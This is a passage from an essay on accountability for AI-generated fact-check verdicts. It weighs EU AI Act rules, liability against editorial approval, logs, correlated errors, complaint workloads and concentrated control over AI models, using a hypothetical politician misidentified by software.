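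Under the guidance, a chatbot's news summary does not count as published if only the user who asked for it can see it, so a private answer about Keller would fall outside the rule. A chatbot's public reply under a popular post does seem to count, because the Commission defines published text as text available to a fairly large and indefinite number of people.

This year's regulation amending the AI Act postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 but left the substance of these transparency duties unchanged, according to *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Goodwin. National authorities do most of the enforcement, and fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of global annual turnover, according to Ropes & Gray, another law firm. None of that money would go to Keller. The Munich court noted that the only remedy the Act adds to those people already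 have is a complaint to the authority.

Disclosing the use of AI also does little to improve accuracy. Readers who see "Written by AI" know to be careful, but they can't tell from the label that the software has confused two women with the same name.

### Liability without approval

Defenders of automation can cite the Munich ruling and reply that an operator can be accountable for every item without approving each one. Carmakers are liable for defective brakes even if they haven't driven each car. An operator who has to pay for wrong verdicts also has a reason to prevent them, and can choose the cheapest way to do so.

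The strength of that reason depends on how much review costs and how much compensation it saves. Suppose an operator publishes 10,000 verdicts a year and 2 per cent, or 200, are wrong. If one wrong verdict in 20 seriously harms a named person, there are ten victims. Compensating them at €20,000 each costs €200,000, or €20 per verdict published. A reviewer who caught 70 per cent of the errors would save the operator €14 per verdict. If review costs €30 per verdict, the operator will skip it and compensate the victims.

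That may be a reasonable choice if money can repair the harm and every victim gets paid. But many people won't notice the error, can't afford a lawyer or would rather not repeat the accusation in court. If only one victim in ten makes a successful claim, wrong verdicts cost the operator an average of €2 for every verdict it issues, and review saves just €1.40. The readers misled by the other 190 errors will usually have no claim. Liability therefore gives the operator less reason to take care than the full harm would justify.

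A legal claim is also worth little if the operator is anonymous or has no money, which could be true of some of the accounts that write notes on X. Small newsrooms also have little money, and a single award of €20,000 would use up the smallest ones' annual budget. The IFCN has a legal defence fund for fact-checkers, and automated publishers could similarly pool the risk or buy insurance.

Money can't undo every harm. If the false verdict on Keller appears two days before an election and she loses, a court may compensate her a year later, but the voters won't get to vote again. Requiring an editor's approval before publication can prevent this, but only if the editor catches the mistake. An editor who habitually accepts the machine's output doesn't protect Keller much, even though she can blame the editor afterward.

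### Records and memories

A good log can be a better record of a machine's mistake than an editor's memory. Asked six months later why the newsroom called Keller a liar, an editor might remember only that the records looked convincing. The log would show that the software had searched for her name, opened one company record and never compared dates of birth. The newsroom could also use the log to find every other verdict that relied on the same kind of match.

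Keller benefits only if she can see the log. In Munich, Google did not concede that its search engine had displayed the disputed summaries, so the publishers had to support their claim with emailed copies and a printout. Google was far better placed to know what its system had shown. An operator's records improve accountability only if the operator must keep them and show them to the people its verdicts harm.

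A log can't fully justify a verdict either, because it records what the software did but not whether that was fair. If Keller had taken a fee from the developer ten years before entering politics, the newsroom would have to decide whether her denial was false, misleading or true in the sense she intended, and then argue for that judgement. A model can write the argument, but somebody has to defend it when Keller objects.

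### Fifty mistakes against one party

Suppose a desk publishes 1,000 verdicts, half on each of two parties, and 50 are wrong. If the errors are evenly split, 25 concern each party. If they all concern one party, 10 per cent of the verdicts on that party are wrong and none of those on the other. Accuracy is 95 per cent in both cases, but the errors in the second could affect an election.

Human fact-checkers also make biased errors, but a politician who thinks one of 20 independent newsrooms is unfair can point to another. If all 20 rely on the same model, they can all make the same mistake, and readers may take their agreement as confirmation.

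The standard reply is that repeated errors are easier to find and fix. An auditor who rechecked 100 of the desk's verdicts on each party would expect to find about ten errors for one party and none for the other. Once the engineers found the cause, they could correct both old and future verdicts, which is much faster than retraining 20 editorial teams. The reply is good for operators who run such audits and publish the results. It is weaker for errors with no obvious pattern. Software that confuses people who share a name will do most harm to people with common names, and an audit that compares parties wouldn't show that harm.

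Human fact-checkers also disagree, as the hired professionals in the study of Grok's verdicts often did, so we can't assume a person would have reached the right answer. This disagreement makes accountability more important, because reasonable people can contest more of the verdicts. If two competent fact-checkers could have reached opposite conclusions about Keller, she needs a detailed explanation of the verdict she received.

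The strongest moral objection to requiring an editor's approval is that unchecked claims also harm people. Suppose a false post accuses Keller of taking a bribe, and no newsroom has time to examine it. An automated verdict could clear her within minutes, but requiring approval would leave the accusation unanswered. When the villagers receive a false message about child kidnappers, the delay could be fatal.

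Keller has a stronger complaint against a newsroom that publishes a wrong verdict about her than against one that never checked the claim, because the newsroom that publishes has harmed her itself. If a newsroom never looked at the claim, it has said nothing false about her, and whoever invented the bribe is most to blame. Still, if an automated system would protect a hundred people for each one it wronged, it would be hard to defend keeping it switched off just to keep the newsroom from making mistakes.

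The ratio of correct to wrong endorsements has to be measured, and RealTiCheck's was only about seven to one. Even a good ratio doesn't remove the operator's obligations to Keller.

### What greater accuracy changes

Better models weaken some parts of the argument a good deal. They produce fewer wrong verdicts, which harm fewer people and mislead fewer readers, so there is less reason to have an editor read everything. At some level of accuracy, an editor who overruled the machine would introduce mistakes more often than correct them.

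Other parts of the argument don't depend on accuracy. A false accusation harms Keller just as much if it is the system's only error that year, and she still needs reasons, a correction and perhaps compensation. Whether she gets them depends on who runs the system and what the law requires of them, and a more accurate model doesn't make an anonymous operator easier to find.

Greater accuracy can even make it harder for Keller to get a fair hearing. Suppose a system publishes a million verdicts a year and 0.5 per cent are wrong. If everyone it misjudges complains, there are 5,000 justified complaints. If 1 per cent of the people it judges correctly also complain, that adds 9,950 unjustified ones, so about a third of all complaints are justified. If a better model cuts the error rate to 0.05 per cent and people complain at the same rates, there are 500 justified complaints and 9,995 unjustified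 ones, so fewer than one in 20 is justified. Staff who have just rejected 30 unjustified complaints in a row may well reject Keller's too.

The total workload also matters. A newsroom that makes 50 mistakes in 1,000 verdicts has an error rate of 5 per cent. The million-verdict system has an error rate of only 0.5 per cent, but it makes 5,000 mistakes. At two hours each, its roughly 15,000 complaints would take almost 30,000 hours to answer, which is full-time work for about 18 people. An operator that had replaced its staff with automation would have to hire some of them back to answer complaints, or leave most complaints unanswered.

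The argument therefore gives strong reasons for requiring an identifiable party to answer for every verdict, however accurate the verdicts are. It doesn't establish the rest of its conclusion, that this party must have approved every verdict in advance. Advance approval still matters when an error would do lasting harm and an editor has a good chance of catching it, but both conditions vary from claim to claim.

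### Control over what counts as true

An operator could meet every demand in the accountability argument and still have too much power. A company might give reasons for its verdicts, correct mistakes within an hour and compensate victims generously. But if most newsrooms and platforms used its model, its choices about which sources to trust and how to treat disputed subjects would affect what a large part of the public believed. Keller could get her correction, but nobody outside the company could change the rules behind the verdict.

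Greater accuracy could increase this risk, because the best model will attract the most users. Tests may not reveal a slant, because they need questions with agreed answers, and a company or government has the most room to influence verdicts where people disagree. The risk is already a practical one on X, whose own software wrote just over half of the visible Community Notes in June 2026.

Fact-checkers depended on one company, Meta, before they used its models. Among the participants in Meta's programme who answered the IFCN survey, 37.7 per cent got more than half of their 2025 revenue from Meta. The company did not decide individual verdicts, but its exemption for politicians' own speech influenced which claims fact-checkers could afford to check.

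Governments are a more serious danger because they can control both a model and the courts. In the IFCN survey, 29.2 per cent of organisations reported pressure, restrictions or interference from government authorities in 2025. A government that wants to influence 50 independent newsrooms has to pressure each of them, but if all 50 use one model, pressuring the company that makes it may be enough.

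*The future of fact-checking in the algorithmic society* (Stremlau, Mota and Gonzalez, 2026) summarises a commentary by Asmolov on how authoritarian states appropriate fact-checking. A state can turn crowdsourced checking into propaganda in which citizens take part, or influence AI systems so that they repeat official narratives. The IFCN Code excludes organisations if a state, party or politician controls their editorial work, though it allows public funding if editorial control is clearly separate. But it has no equivalent test for the models that members use. A newsroom could therefore meet the Code's independence rule while using a state-influenced model to choose evidence and draft verdicts.

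Asmolov would rather have AI systems "surface competing interpretations" and show the assumptions behind them than act as arbiters of truth. This would suit a dispute over whether a benefit cut was fair, or over which of several income comparisons matters most. It would work badly in Keller's case, because the payment went to another woman, and presenting that fact as one interpretation among several would leave Keller under suspicion. A state that wanted to hide an atrocity might also be content with a machine that presented the state's denial as a competing view. Somebody still has to decide which questions have a factual answer, and that decision is safer with many independent fact-checkers than with one model maker or ministry.
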